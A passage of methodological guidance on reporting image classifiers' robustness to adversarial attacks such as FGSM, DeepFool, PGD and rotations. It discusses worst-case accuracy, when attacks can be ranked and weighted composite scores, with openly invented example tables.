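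Researchers should plot accuracy against the size of the perturbation until accuracy falls to chance or below. For FGSM and DeepFool, the horizontal axis is a pixel norm. A rotation and shift attack has two or three limits, so they can scale these together, for example from 0° and 0 pixels to 30° and 3 pixels, and plot accuracy against the fraction of the full limits. The two horizontal axes have no common unit, so one curve lying below the other does not show that its attack is stronger.

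Human ratings can supply the missing unit. If the experimenter has asked people the same question about both kinds of change at several sizes, they can plot accuracy against the share of people who notice the change, or who no longer recognise the object. LPIPS and SSIM can go in a separate table. Curl and colleagues argue for reporting several measures alongside the success rate. Shirian and colleagues compare distances only on images where both attacks succeeded. Otherwise, an attack that fails on the difficult images can seem to make smaller changes only because its average excludes those images.

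The experimenter should record the outcome of every attack on every image. The most useful summary is then the worst-case accuracy over all attacks, which counts an image as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. AutoAttack combines the results of its attacks in the same way.

Carlini and colleagues recommend this figure because it can rank two defences even when, as often happens, each does better under a different attack. It also shows how much each attack contributes. The following results are invented, and assume 1,000 images, a network with 90% clean accuracy, and attack limits at which 95% of people still recognise the object.

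| Attack | Limit | Accuracy | Worst case without this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, all step sizes up to the limit | 16/255 | 44% | 12.0% |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ version | 16/255 | 40% | 12.4% |
| PGD, ten starting points | 16/255 | 31% | 17.0% |
| Rotation and shift, full grid | 30°, 3 pixels | 35% | 30.0% |
| All four | – | 12.0% | – |

Accuracy is lowest under PGD, but leaving out the rotations and shifts would hide the most errors. Worst-case accuracy would then appear to be 30% instead of 12%, because 180 images fail only under a rotation or shift. FGSM adds nothing, since other attacks find every error it causes. An attack's contribution depends on which other attacks are included, so it doesn't measure strength either. DeepFool and FGSM might each contribute much more if the experimenter dropped PGD.

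The experimenter can rank attacks whose limits use the same norm, as long as their curves don't cross. One attack also ranks above another if it fully searches an allowed set that contains the other's. If the experimenter sets the limits for FGSM and rotation by asking people the same question, those attacks can be ranked too, but the ranking holds only for that question and that network. In all other cases, the experimenter should report the attacks side by side without ranking them. Carlini and colleagues apply the same principle to defences. They consider it meaningless to compare a model built to resist small changes to every pixel with one built to resist large changes to a few.

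Each result should come with the software version, the settings and the number of images. Carlini and colleagues also ask for released code and trained models, so that others can repeat the attacks. They prefer a few varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long list of near-duplicates. For example, FGSM, its many-step version and PGD together cover only one kind of change to an image.

### When someone needs a single number

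Curves, ratings and unranked attacks don't give a decision to someone who has to choose between two models. A weighted score can, as long as the weights are stated openly as a choice. For example, if model A has 50% accuracy under pixel attacks and 20% under rotations, and model B has 35% and 45%, which model scores higher depends on the weights.

| Weight on pixel attacks | Weight on rotations | Model A | Model B |
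|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 44% | 37% |

Model B wins with equal weights, but model A wins once pixel attacks count for more than 62.5% of the total. A company whose cameras often hang crooked might put most of the weight on rotations, while one that worries about deliberately altered uploads might favor pixel attacks. A company that can't estimate its weights precisely may only need to know whether pixel attacks should count for more or less than 62.5%.

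Giving every attack equal weight is also a choice that affects rankings. One of the six attacks in ImageNet-UA moves pixels, compared with two of the nine in *MultiRobustBench*, so a model that resists displacement well would rank higher on the second benchmark for that reason alone. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) proposes a composite score for models of tabular data, calculated as 100 minus the unweighted average of targeted errors, errors of any kind, and the loss of performance. The first two terms overlap, since a targeted error is also an error, so weighting the three terms equally doesn't give equal weight to three separate weaknesses.

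The worst case over all attacks is also a single number and needs no weights, but it can't be computed from each model's two accuracies. Model A's worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and model B's from 0% to 35%, depending on whether the two attacks fool the model on the same images. The worst case also depends on which attacks are included and how large their limits are. Dai and colleagues point out that including one attack no model can resist would reduce every model's score to the level of guessing, so the score could no longer be used to distinguish good models from bad ones.
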